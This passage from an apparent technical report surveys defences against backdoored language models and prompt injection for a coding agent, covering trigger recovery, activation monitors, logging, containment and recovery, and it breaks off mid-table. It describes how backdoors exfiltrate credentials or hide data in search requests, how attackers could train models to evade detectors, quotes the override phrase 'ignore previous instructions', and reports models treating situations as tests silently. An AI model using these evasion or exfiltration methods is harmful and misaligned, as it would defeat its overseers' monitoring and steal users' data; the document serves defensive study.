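The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because parts of it often work too. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five tokens in their DEPLOYMENT trigger. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and in some cases the vertical bar alone was enough. The Llama models usually responded to any three of the five tokens, while the Phi models were less tolerant of missing tokens. They found no clear link between this tolerance and model size or fine-tuning method.

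Other work has found the same with different kinds of trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could also produce the harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a model to stop refusing requests when a prompt referred to Joe Biden. The names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off this behavior, up to 97 percent of the time.

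A defender shouldn't count on this tolerance, though. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model further on inputs that nearly match the trigger, so that it responds only to the exact trigger.

### When the trigger is a topic

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built a backdoor that activates when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The model then ignores the user's request and replies with a quotation from the villain, Voldemort. Merely mentioning Harry Potter doesn't trigger it, and there is no fixed string to memorise. About 5 percent of the training examples contained the trigger.

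The team let this model write freely 512 times, and only one output was related to the backdoor. That output was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. This was a test of the idea that backdoored models leak their poisoned examples, not of Microsoft's whole scanner. But the scanner keeps only fragments that recur across many outputs, so it would almost certainly have discarded that question.

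Their own method compares the suspect model with a clean public model, called the anchor. Both models turn a prompt into long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, at each layer. The team fine-tunes the anchor on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match the suspect's. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The team then runs both models on a new set of prompts and scores each prompt *x*:

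score(*x*) = sum over all layers of the distance between the two models' activations on *x*

A high score means the suspect is processing the prompt in a way the anchor never learned. Prompts on subjects close to the trigger tend to score high too, so the inspector can find the right subject area without guessing the trigger.

To test this, the team had a language model write 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one subject, and ranked the groups by score. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group on Harry Potter came first, although none of its prompts triggered the backdoor. For a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, groups about deployment came first. Another backdoor appeared only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy, and separate groups related to each half of that condition scored high.

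The method worked to some degree on all eight backdoored models. The rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 means every relevant group is at the top, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The test slightly favored the method because the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand.

The method is weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string, which has no related subjects. Two of the models stopped refusing requests when a prompt ended in a secret string. The ranking could not reveal the string, but requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks ranked near the top, which strongly suggested that someone had tampered with the refusals. Results also got much worse when the anchor came from a different model family than the suspect model. Because the output is a ranking, some group comes first even when the model is clean, so a person still has to judge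 whether the top result is a sign of tampering.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by penalising the Harry Potter model during training whenever its activations differed from the anchor's. The table shows the results of applying the penalty to both ordinary prompts and near misses.

| Strength of the penalty | How often the trigger worked | Rank of the Harry Potter group (of 518) |
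|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it. That seems too optimistic for a coding agent, because an unreliable backdoor can still succeed over many attempts, and an inspector might stop reading before the 86th group. Hughes and colleagues also trained backdoored models with a similar penalty, applied to prompts without the trigger. In two small models, a backdoor that made the tone of answers very negative still worked 79 to 93 percent of the time, while backdoors that removed refusals mostly failed. Nobody has tested whether Haselhorst and colleagues' method would catch the backdoors that still worked.

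Other attempts to recover a trigger with a meaning have had mixed results. Qin, Hua and colleagues used a model's internal activity to infer which circumstances, such as a particular year, cause a known hidden action. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger. A firm would want to try this only on a copy of the model.

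### Testing from the outside

A customer who can only send prompts and read replies can't measure attention or activations, and random prompts are unlikely to help much in finding the trigger. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street, which had put backdoors into three models with 671 billion weights each. An automated assistant sent the models a wide variety of prompts, without success.

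In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) send the model's reply back to it as the next prompt and repeat this up to ten times. They tested the method on six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion weights, starting from 20 everyday prompts such as "Tell me a joke". In one case, a conversation that began with a coffee recipe drifted into a request for the key to a payment account, which set off the backdoor.

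The loop exposed five of the six models, although only 23 of the 120 conversations (19.2 percent) reached a trigger. Sending the same prompt ten times exposed just one model. The loop also raised two false alarms, both on the clean version of a Llama model, because the program that checked the replies reacted to harmless mentions of surveillance. It raised only one alarm on the backdoored version, so the test couldn't tell the two apart. Stopping after four steps would have caught the same five models without any false alarms, using at most 80 prompts per model. But Hasan and Hossain found this limit using the same results, so it needs a new test.

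The loop probably works for much the same reason as the first step of Microsoft's scanner. A model that receives its own reply as a user message starts writing like a user, and 80 percent of the user messages in this study's training data were triggers. Hasan and Hossain put the share in realistic attacks at 1 to 3 percent and say their method might do much worse there. Their backdoors also printed the name of an attack, which is far easier to spot than a subtle security hole.

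ToxScreen, a collection of about 800 backdoored models, is used to test methods for a defender who knows which behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. The simplest method in the study needs only the model's replies to prompts. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts, then ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used the slope of the loss to build a trigger never found the real one. They produced generic jailbreaks, which are strings that get around a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

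However, the researchers had added the real trigger to the list and put every candidate in the trigger's correct position. The test shows that a defender can recognise the trigger after trying it, not that they would think to try it. Testing single tokens from the list takes about 3.6 million prompts, and testing every pair would take about 86 billion.

A high score doesn't prove that someone planted the trigger, either. In one model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97 percent of the random tokens made it call unsafe requests safe. A defender who has the model's weights can narrow the list of candidates by measuring how strongly each one disrupts the link between the prompt and the weights responsible for a behaviour such as refusing. Real triggers usually disrupted this link more than jailbreaks did, so the test removed most of the false candidates.

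### What the firm should run

The software firm has the weights, so it should start by running a scanner like Microsoft's on the base model with the adapter attached. The scanner's final test should look for what the firm fears most, such as commands nobody asked for or connections to unfamiliar addresses. Pallakonda and colleagues' command classifier could do part of this. The firm should also test every promising string, and a few variations of it, on the base model alone.

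The firm should then look for triggers that are topics or dates. The base model is a convenient anchor for Haselhorst and colleagues' method because it differs from the agent's model only in the adapter. The test prompts should cover what the agent will encounter in use, including the firm's products, customers, software libraries, file paths and future dates. The firm can then run the agent in isolation on the highest-ranked subjects and read the commands it issues. To check the base model itself, the firm would need an anchor from another source and should expect a weaker signal.

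If the contractor offered the model only as an online service, the firm could still run the output-to-input loop, which takes minutes. It could also try a list of plausible triggers instead of random tokens. Testing 500 names, dates and file paths on each of 20 typical tasks would take 10,000 prompts.

A hit proves that a certain input produces the bad behaviour. If the same input doesn't produce it in the base model, the adapter is the cause, though the contractor may not have known about the problem. If it does, the cause could be a backdoor in the base model or an ordinary weakness. The firm doesn't need to know which before refusing to use the model, since an attacker could exploit either.

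A clean result proves much less. Suppose one adapter in 100 has a backdoor and the scanner never flags a clean adapter. If the scanner catches 88 percent of backdoors, as it did with fixed replies, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 810. But if only a quarter of the backdoors the firm might face produce fixed replies, and the scanner misses all the others, the chance falls only to about 1 in 130.

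## Watching a model while it works

A backdoor that every scan has missed does no harm until its trigger appears in a prompt. A monitor then doesn't have to guess what the trigger might be, because it is in the text the model is about to act on. A defender can check the input text, the numbers the model computes from it, and the actions the model takes. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

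### Screening the input

An input screen checks a prompt before it reaches the model. The simplest screens look for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Others look for signs that someone has put instructions where only data should be. Zhang and colleagues give several examples. A screen can compare a text with a cleaned-up copy to find invisible characters, which attackers insert to hide a word from filters. It can flag a document that somebody changed shortly before the agent fetched it. It can also check that a tool's output has the expected form, which would catch a sentence about deleting a folder in a field that should contain only "true" or "false".

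Screens can look for backdoor triggers too. A tool called ONION removes words from a prompt and checks whether the rest becomes much more predictable, since a rare trigger word tends to make a sentence less predictable. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested ONION on prompts for 75 backdoored adapters. It caught 72.1 percent of the prompts that contained a trigger and passed 94.4 percent of the clean ones. It would probably do worse against a trigger that fits the text, such as the name of a software library the firm uses every day.

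Prompt injection is harder to screen for because the attacker can phrase an instruction in many ways. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, compared it with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model takes in instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, so it has no such separation.

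David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" it. Marking outside text as data makes an attack harder, but the model can still follow instructions in the marked text. The NCSC therefore advises putting more effort into limiting what a hijacked system can do.

Some people who build or test these systems now say much the same. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June. *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the head of a company that sells an agent platform said in December that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection".

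Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for one of its models. The model scored 99.99 percent against instructions in the user's own message but 97.13 percent against instructions in outside material, where a coding agent encounters most of them. If the lower score is the share of attacks that fail, and attempts are independent, an attacker who files 24 bug reports containing planted instructions has about a 50 percent chance that at least one works. The software firm should still run a screen, because it costs little and stops careless attackers, but it shouldn't assume that a prompt is safe because it passes.

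### Probes

A linear probe is a simple test on a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from a prompt. To build one, a researcher collects activations from prompts that set off a backdoor and from prompts that don't, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other:

direction = average activation with the backdoor active − average activation otherwise

The probe scores a new prompt by multiplying each number in the prompt's activation by the matching number in the direction and adding up the results. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) with the backdoor active and (1, 1) otherwise. The direction would be (2, 0). A new activation of (2.8, 0.9) would score 5.6 and one of (1.1, 1.2) would score 2.2, so a threshold of 4 would separate them. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but scoring them still takes very little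 computation compared with running the model.

Reese and colleagues tested such probes on 40 language models from TrojAI, some with several backdoors. They trained a probe at every layer for each backdoor and recorded the best layer's ROC-AUC. These scores averaged 0.935. Performance usually levelled off after the fourth layer, which suggests that the backdoor's effect is present early in the computation.

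The team also checked that the probes weren't just recognising the last word of the trigger. When it added that word to the clean prompts, the accuracy of probes at the very start of the model fell to chance. Probes at later layers still worked, so they were detecting more than that word.

The mean combines two groups of backdoors with very different scores. The mean best score was 0.998 for backdoors whose training examples placed the response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 for those whose examples placed it at a random later point. A likely reason is that the probe used only the activation at the end of the trigger, when a delayed response might still be many words away. The labels may also have contributed, because the team counted a backdoor as active only if the response appeared within 50 tokens.

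The gap matters even more at a threshold a firm could use. The estimates below assume that the scores of triggered and clean prompts follow bell curves of equal width.

| Position of the response in training | ROC-AUC | Caught with 1% false positives | Caught with 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the trigger | 0.998 | 96% | 84% |
| At a random later point | 0.865 | 22% | 6% |

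All of these probes learned from examples of the trigger they were meant to catch. A firm that had such examples would already know that its model was backdoored and could refuse to use it. The results show that a backdoor leaves a recognisable trace in a model's activations, but not that a defender could find that trace without knowing the trigger. Using the test results to choose the best layer also slightly inflates the scores.

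### Monitoring an adapter without knowing the trigger

LoRAScan, the tool that Obidov and colleagues built, needs no examples of a trigger. It suits the software firm's situation, in which the firm trusts the base model but not the adapter. An adapter changes the model at many places, and at each one its matrix *A* turns the incoming activation into a much shorter list of numbers. Obidov and colleagues found that a trigger tends to produce an unusually strong response from *A* at just a few tokens. LoRAScan measures this with

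spike = *M* × log(1 + *M* / average)

where *M* is the strongest response to any token in the prompt and the average is taken over all its tokens. With an average of 1, a peak of 2 gives a spike score of 2.2, while a peak of 6 gives 11.7. The score therefore rises quickly when one token stands out.

Before the firm deploys the adapter, LoRAScan runs 40 ordinary prompts and records the spike score at every place the adapter modifies. It keeps the 5 percent of places where the score varies least, because an unusual score is easiest to notice where scores are normally steady. For each new prompt, it measures how far the score at each of those places is above its normal level, averages the differences, and rejects the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold.

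Monitoring the steadiest 5 percent of places caught 98.49 percent of the prompts with a trigger, compared with 81 percent for monitoring every place and 55 percent for monitoring a random 5 percent. The test covered five base models and five ways of planting a backdoor, with 12,475 triggered prompts and as many clean ones. The table compares LoRAScan with three other detectors. The overall rates for ConfGuard and BEAT are averages of their results for each model and type of backdoor.

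| Detector | What it examines | Triggered prompts rejected | False alarms per million clean prompts | Delay per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRAScan | The adapter's activations | 98.5% | 34,000 | 30 ms |
| ONION | The words of the prompt | 72.1% | 56,000 | 14 ms |
| ConfGuard | The model's confidence as it writes | 46.6% | 393,000 | 59 ms |
| BEAT | The prompt's effect on the model's refusals | 14.4% | 66,000 | 163 ms |

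Obidov and colleagues ran the other three with their original settings, so a firm that tuned them might get better results. ConfGuard caught every backdoor that made the model refuse requests, because refusals use stock phrases to which the model assigns very high probability. It caught few of the other backdoors.

LoRAScan passed 96.59 percent of clean prompts and wrongly flagged the other 3.41 percent, or about 34,000 per million. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, a million prompts would include 100 triggers. LoRAScan would catch about 98 of them, so only about one alarm in 350 would be real.

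The false-alarm rate was also far higher than the threshold was designed to give. If clean scores followed a bell curve, the threshold would flag about 1,000 clean prompts per million. This may be partly because LoRAScan uses the same 40 prompts to choose the places and to define their normal level, which makes those places look steadier than they are. Randomly chosen places gave fewer false alarms, about 15,000 per million, which fits this explanation.

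A coding agent could do even worse, since it works from long files and command outputs. The highest response among 10,000 tokens tends to be higher than the highest among 50, even if nothing is wrong. The firm should therefore set the threshold with prompts from its own agent's work instead of the general-purpose instructions that Obidov and colleagues used.

The backdoors in the test removed refusals, added refusals or made answers negative, so it isn't known how well LoRAScan would catch an adapter that adds a malicious shell command. The triggers were words and phrases, and a trigger that is a topic spread across a whole prompt might not produce a sharp spike. LoRAScan also isn't designed to find a backdoor in the base model.

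### Looking for a feature that signals the trigger

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation into parts that are easier to interpret. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and represents each activation as a combination of a few of them. If one feature appeared only when a trigger was present, a monitor could detect the trigger by checking for that feature.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for such features in language models with 1 and 8 billion weights. The models have harmless backdoors that switch the output from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. They compared triggered prompts with ordinary text and with translation requests, so that a feature for "French" would not be mistaken for a feature for the trigger. They scored each feature by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if the feature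 appears on nearly all triggered prompts and almost never on others.

The table shows the best scores from one layer of the larger model, grouped by how often the trigger appeared in the SAE's training text.

| Share of SAE training examples with a trigger | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| About 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| None | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The last row is closest to the firm's situation. Its scores look promising, but the researchers still used triggered prompts to pick the best feature out of tens of thousands. A firm that didn't know the trigger wouldn't know which feature to watch. At a deeper layer, the best French score without triggers in the training text was only 0.17.

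TrojAI's attempt was less successful. Reese and colleagues describe an SAE trained on a question-answering model with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". The test team compared the features that appeared when the input contained the trigger, the harmless word "talkative" or neither, but could not identify a feature for the backdoor. Both studies used a single known trigger, which should be an easy case.

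Antoun and colleagues also found that a feature can detect a trigger without affecting the backdoor. One feature had a perfect score for the French trigger, yet switching off the candidate features from the same SAE did not stop the model from writing French. Switching off features elsewhere in the same layer cut the rate of French answers from 82 to 3 percent. A monitor needs only a feature that detects the trigger, but an engineer who deleted that feature might wrongly think the backdoor was gone.

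### Translating activations into text

Another approach describes an activation in plain words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together at Anthropic. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If the text leaves out something important, the rebuilt activation will be wrong, so training favours informative descriptions.

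Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those with access to the descriptions did better. The method could help detect an unknown backdoor because it doesn't require examples of the trigger. However, training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, whether or not it is true, so the team checked its findings by other means.

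In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor a model's activations while it is in use. The alternative, reading the model's outputs and written reasoning, may become less dependable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

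All these methods require access to the activations, which the software firm has because it runs its own model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code, along with trained translators for several popular open models, so the firm might not have to train one itself.

### Which log reveals which threat

An attack on an agent has to produce some action or answer, whatever happens inside the model. Zhang and colleagues list 14 threats to applications built on language models and propose records that would reveal them. The table covers nine of these threats and leaves out model theft, watermark removal, gradual drift in behaviour, misinformation and misuse by users.

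| Threat | What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Prompts, fetched documents with their sources and hashes, tool outputs | Instructions where there should be data |
| Inputs disguised to evade filters | Original and cleaned-up text | Invisible characters, or far more tokens than the length suggests |
| Gradual manipulation over a conversation | A safety score for each turn, and every change to the agent's memory | Falling scores, or a memory entry from an unauthorised source |
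| Overload and endless loops | Tokens, steps and tool calls per request | The same tool call again and again |
| Poisoning of live data | User ratings with their source and time, changes to the document index | A burst of top ratings from one group of addresses |
| Tampering with the live model | Changes to stored models, signature checks, access to the model's memory | An update from outside the approved release process |
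| Leaks of sensitive data | Which user received which document, results of scans for personal data | A document that the user has no right to see |
| Leaks between customers | Each reuse of a stored answer, with the customer's identity | One customer's data in another's output |
| Extraction of training data | Sequences of queries, requests for word probabilities | Thousands of nearly identical prompts |

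To detect leaks between customers, Zhang and colleagues suggest planting a unique made-up string in one customer's data and searching every other customer's outputs for it. A match is strong evidence of a leak, since the string has no other reason to appear.

This position paper proposes these warning signs but doesn't measure how often they are right. It also excludes attacks during training, so the firm has to add learned backdoors to the list itself. To detect one, the firm should log the user's request, every command, the destination of any data, and the hash of the adapter in use, then look for commands it can't explain from the request.

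David C recommends recording failed tool calls as well. Attackers usually need several attempts to get an injection right, so a run of strange errors may be the first sign of an attack. These records help less if the attacker can practise elsewhere. The firm's base model and adapter are both public, so an attacker could perfect an injection on a private copy and succeed on the first real attempt.

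A full log of an agent's input and output contains any password the agent handles, so anyone who can open the log can read the password. Zhang and colleagues advise masking sensitive fields before storage, tracking what share of them the software masks, and recording who reads the logs.

### False alarms in live use

Collecting logs is much easier than finding the few entries that matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests in what they had been told was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. No attacker was involved, but the search still meant finding a handful of harmful actions in a very large set of records.

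Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, and it found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs where the model also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing files for an outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January, evidence of which had been in the company's records for about seven months.

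Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 percent), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At one minute per transcript, one person would have needed about 77 working years to read the flagged transcripts, so the second stage had to be automated too. Live monitoring is harder because it requires decisions within seconds, and nobody knows in advance what kind of incident to look for.

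False alarms are especially disruptive if the monitor blocks whatever it flags. An agent may call its model dozens of times during one task, and the monitor could wrongly block any of those calls. If errors are independent, LoRAScan's false-positive rate gives a task with 20 calls about a 50 percent chance of at least one wrongly blocked call, and developers would soon switch off a monitor that interrupted their work that often.

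The firm could instead use an alarm to decide which commands need a closer look. If its agent handles 1,000 prompts a day, LoRAScan would wrongly flag about 34. The firm could send the commands that follow each flagged prompt to a language model that compares them with the user's request, as Pallakonda and colleagues did. In their test, that check cleared 89 percent of the false alarms from a simpler classifier. If it did equally well here, about four false alarms a day would reach a developer. But the check would also have to recognise real attacks, and a subtle security hole in the agent's code might look like exactly what the user asked for.

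Before relying on any monitor, the firm should run it for two weeks without letting it block anything. That would cover about 14,000 prompts, enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 3.4 percent to within about 0.3 percentage points. The firm could then choose a threshold that produces no more alarms than its developers have time to investigate.

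## Limiting the damage and recovering

Any monitor with few enough false alarms for developers to tolerate will miss some attacks, so the firm also needs measures that limit the damage from a compromised model nobody has detected. The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019) records a workshop at which Phil Venables of Goldman Sachs asked how to put an AI system in a "protective harness" that would limit the "blast radius" of a failure. Another speaker, Nicolas Papernot of Google Brain, recommended security principles from 1975, including complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access. For an agent, the software that runs its commands has to make that check, because a backdoored model may not follow a standing instruction such as "never upload passwords."

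In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), the NSA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released guidance on AI agents. The agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency.

### Stopping a credential theft

Suppose the contractor's adapter contains a backdoor like the one Pallakonda and colleagues built. When the trigger appears, the agent reads the developer's credentials and runs a command that sends them to the attacker's cloud storage. The attacker then logs in with them. The measures in the table don't stop the trigger from reaching the model, but blocking any later step stops the attack.

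| Measure | Step it can stop | What still gets through | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few permissions | Reading the credentials | Theft of credentials the agent needs for its own work | Developers have to publish and deploy code themselves |
| A fresh, isolated machine for each task | Reading credentials left over from other work | Theft of anything copied in for the task | Slower starts, and no testing on live systems |
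| Human approval | Running the upload command | Commands that someone approves without reading | Waiting, and developers' time |
| A check by another supplier's model | Running the upload command | Commands that seem to fit the request | Computing, delay and false alarms |
| A list of allowed destinations | Sending the data | Uploads to the attacker's account at an approved service | Blocked documentation and downloads |
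| Short-lived credentials | Logging in | An attacker who logs in within minutes | Extra software, and interruptions to long tasks |

The firm should start by limiting the agent's permissions. If the agent has its own account, which can only read one repository and propose changes to it, a thief gets one credential that can't approve or publish code. The firm loses little by setting this limit because a developer already approves each change.

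If the list of allowed destinations includes an entire storage provider, an attacker with an account at that provider can still receive stolen data. The list should allow only the firm's own storage account. Enforcing this requires sending the agent's traffic through a program that can read each request.

Short-lived credentials help most against slow attackers. Suppose each credential lasts an hour and the attacker collects stolen credentials once a day. A credential stolen at a random moment has half an hour left on average, so it has about a 2 percent chance of still working when the attacker tries it. If the attacker's server logs in automatically within seconds, the time limit only shortens the break-in.

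Human approval of every command quickly becomes impractical. Reading 1,000 commands a day at 20 seconds each would take more than five and a half hours, while reading only the 20 hardest to undo would take about seven minutes. CyberScoop reports that the joint guidance recommends human approval for high-impact actions, with the system's designers, not the agent, deciding which actions qualify. Otherwise a backdoored agent could classify its own upload as routine. The approver also has to see the command itself, because the agents in Pallakonda and colleagues' study described only the legitimate work in their replies.

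These measures offer much less protection against an agent that writes a security hole into the code it was asked for, so the firm depends on whoever reviews the code to catch it.

### Data hidden in ordinary requests

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, backdoored three open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion weights so that agents running on them would leak user data through what looks like a web search. When a question contains certain ordinary words from a field such as medicine, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user and puts the data in the address of a search request. This worked on at least 94 percent of triggered questions. Two widely available filters didn't stop it because they inspect the text a search returns, not the request that carries the data out.

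A rule that lets an agent read from the web but not write to it would therefore fail too, unless it also limits which sites the agent can read. Zhang and Pei recommend allowing only approved hosts, limiting how much data each tool can send and how random the addresses can look, and flagging long, unreadable strings. For example, a three-kilobyte credentials file takes up 4,000 characters in the encoding such attacks use. With a limit of 50 characters per request, the agent would need 80 requests to send it, which would be much easier to notice than one.

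Zhang and Pei's most useful suggestion is to prevent any single task from both reading private data and sending external requests, unless someone explicitly allows it. A firm could run one process that reads its code repository and has no internet connection, and another that searches the web and can't see the repository. The agent working on the code couldn't then look up an error message in the middle of a task, so a developer would have to pass the question to the search process. Zhang and Pei haven't tested any of the defences they suggest.

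### A second model from another supplier

The firm can also have a second model check each command against the user's request. Banerjee and Aarne suggested buying models from several developers for this purpose. The benefit depends on whether the two models could share a backdoor.

As an invented example, suppose the checking model misses 10 percent of malicious commands through ordinary mistakes, and that half of all backdoors are in the base model and half in the adapter. If the checker uses the agent's base model without the adapter, a backdoor in the base could disable both, and the check would miss 55 percent of malicious commands. With an unrelated base and a 1 percent chance of a shared compromise, it would miss about 11 percent. This suggests that once the models are unrelated, adding a third supplier would help little compared with improving the checker.

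Models from two suppliers aren't always independent. The suppliers may have fine-tuned the same open-weight model, collected the same poisoned web pages, or trained one model on the other's output. The firm should compare the models' origins, not just the vendors' names. It should also give the checker only the user's request and the proposed command, because an instruction planted in a bug report could hijack both models if both read it.

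The firm doesn't want its source code to leave its premises, so the checker has to be another open-weight model on the firm's own server. This requires more hardware and adds some delay, but if the firm has to switch the first model off, it has a replacement it already knows how to run.

### Responding to a suspected compromise

If the firm finds an upload that nobody asked for, it should respond in this order:

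1. Isolate the agent. Stop new tasks, cut the network connection and disable the agent's own credentials. Leave the machine running for now, because an intruder may have changed the weights in memory and not on disk.
2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the weights, adapter, chat template, standing instructions, stored memory and logs to a place where nobody can edit them. Deleting the adapter at this point would also destroy the best means of finding the trigger.
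3. Compare the files with the signed checkpoints, then replay the suspicious task on an isolated machine, with and without the adapter.
4. Replace every credential the agent could read, from a different machine. If credentials have clearly left the network, this shouldn't wait for the comparison.
5. Return to an earlier version, or to another supplier's model.
6. Review everything the agent has produced since the suspected date.

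The comparison in the third step largely determines what the firm should do in the fifth.

| Finding | Likely cause | What to restore |
|---|---|---|
| The adapter's hash differs from the approved one | Someone replaced the file on the server | The approved adapter, once the intruder is out |
| The hashes match, and the behaviour stops without the adapter | The adapter was already compromised when the contractor signed it | An adapter from different data, preferably from someone else |
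| The hashes match, and the base model behaves the same way alone | A backdoor or an ordinary weakness in the base model | A different base model |
| One document causes the behaviour, in unrelated models too | Prompt injection | The same model, without the document |

The suspected date should be the day the compromised file went into use, which may be months before anyone saw harm. For a swapped file, that day is in the integrity checker's log. For an adapter that arrived compromised, it is the day the adapter was installed.

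The review is likely to be the most expensive step. At 15 minutes each, the nearly 4,000 changes the agent makes in nine months would take one person about six months to read. The firm could start with code that handles logins, network connections and outside packages, and have an unrelated model read the rest. If that model picked out 5 percent for a person to check, checking them would take about 50 hours, though the model would miss some of the subtler security flaws. The agent's output also includes documentation, stored memories and any text the firm has used to train another model, in which case that model may be compromised too.

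### When the earlier version is no cleaner

Reverting to an earlier version works if someone tampered with a finished file, but not if the fault came from training data that the earlier version also learned from. Suppose the contractor released adapters in March, June and September, all trained on one dataset that contained poisoned examples from the start. If the firm reverts from the September adapter to the June one, it will still have a model with the backdoor, even though every signature is valid.

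A developer with checkpoints from the middle of a training run has a similar problem. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the training data, the first one appears, on average, 0.4 percent of the way through the run, so any checkpoint that is certain to be clean is too early to be of almost any use. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few for their backdoor, so a checkpoint from before the 40 percent mark might not have a working backdoor. But that result came from a different backdoor, and the developer would still have to find and remove the remaining poisoned documents before training further.

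If the developer has recorded which data went into each version, an investigator who has traced the poisoned data to one supplier can pick the last version trained without that supplier's data. Otherwise, the developer has to retrain on data it trusts, switch models or try to remove the backdoor.

### What removal achieves

Reese and colleagues conclude from the TrojAI programme that nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance. Existing methods reduce the threat, but defenders can't be certain that the repaired model is clean. The programme scored such methods with a measure called fidelity:

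fidelity = share of the attack success rate removed × share of normal accuracy kept

A method that cuts the attack success rate from 90 to 9 percent and accuracy from 80 to 76 percent has a fidelity of 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. For clean models, fidelity is only the second factor, the fraction of accuracy the method preserves. The table gives results for traffic-sign classifiers.

| Method | Remaining attack success rate | Accuracy of backdoored models afterwards | Accuracy of clean models afterwards |
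|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting weights (pruning) | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% |

Simple pruning had a fidelity of 0.52 and seriously damaged even clean models. The best method leaves the backdoor in the weights and uses a second network, trained on 288 example models, to correct the activations as the classifier runs. The remaining attack success rate of 7 percent may be enough for an attacker who can present the trigger repeatedly.

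Fine-tuning on clean examples, the obvious way to repair a language model, often leaves much of a backdoor in place. Clean examples don't activate the backdoor, so training on them tends to make little change to the weights that store it.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, 2026) get around this by planting a second backdoor and then removing it. They first measured how a trigger changes a model's activations, using the same subtraction of averages that produces a linear probe. For backdoors that serve the same purpose, these changes pointed in similar directions from the middle layers onward, even when one trigger was a random string and the other a writing style. Removing one backdoor might therefore disable the other. The defender fine-tunes the model on 200 examples that link a known dummy trigger to the bad behaviour, then on 200 that link the same trigger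 to good behaviour. Examples of normal refusals keep the first round from weakening the model's safety training.

The team tested this on backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. The table shows how often attacks using three kinds of trigger still succeeded on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The last column is a score for general helpfulness.

| Method | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Helpfulness (out of 10) |
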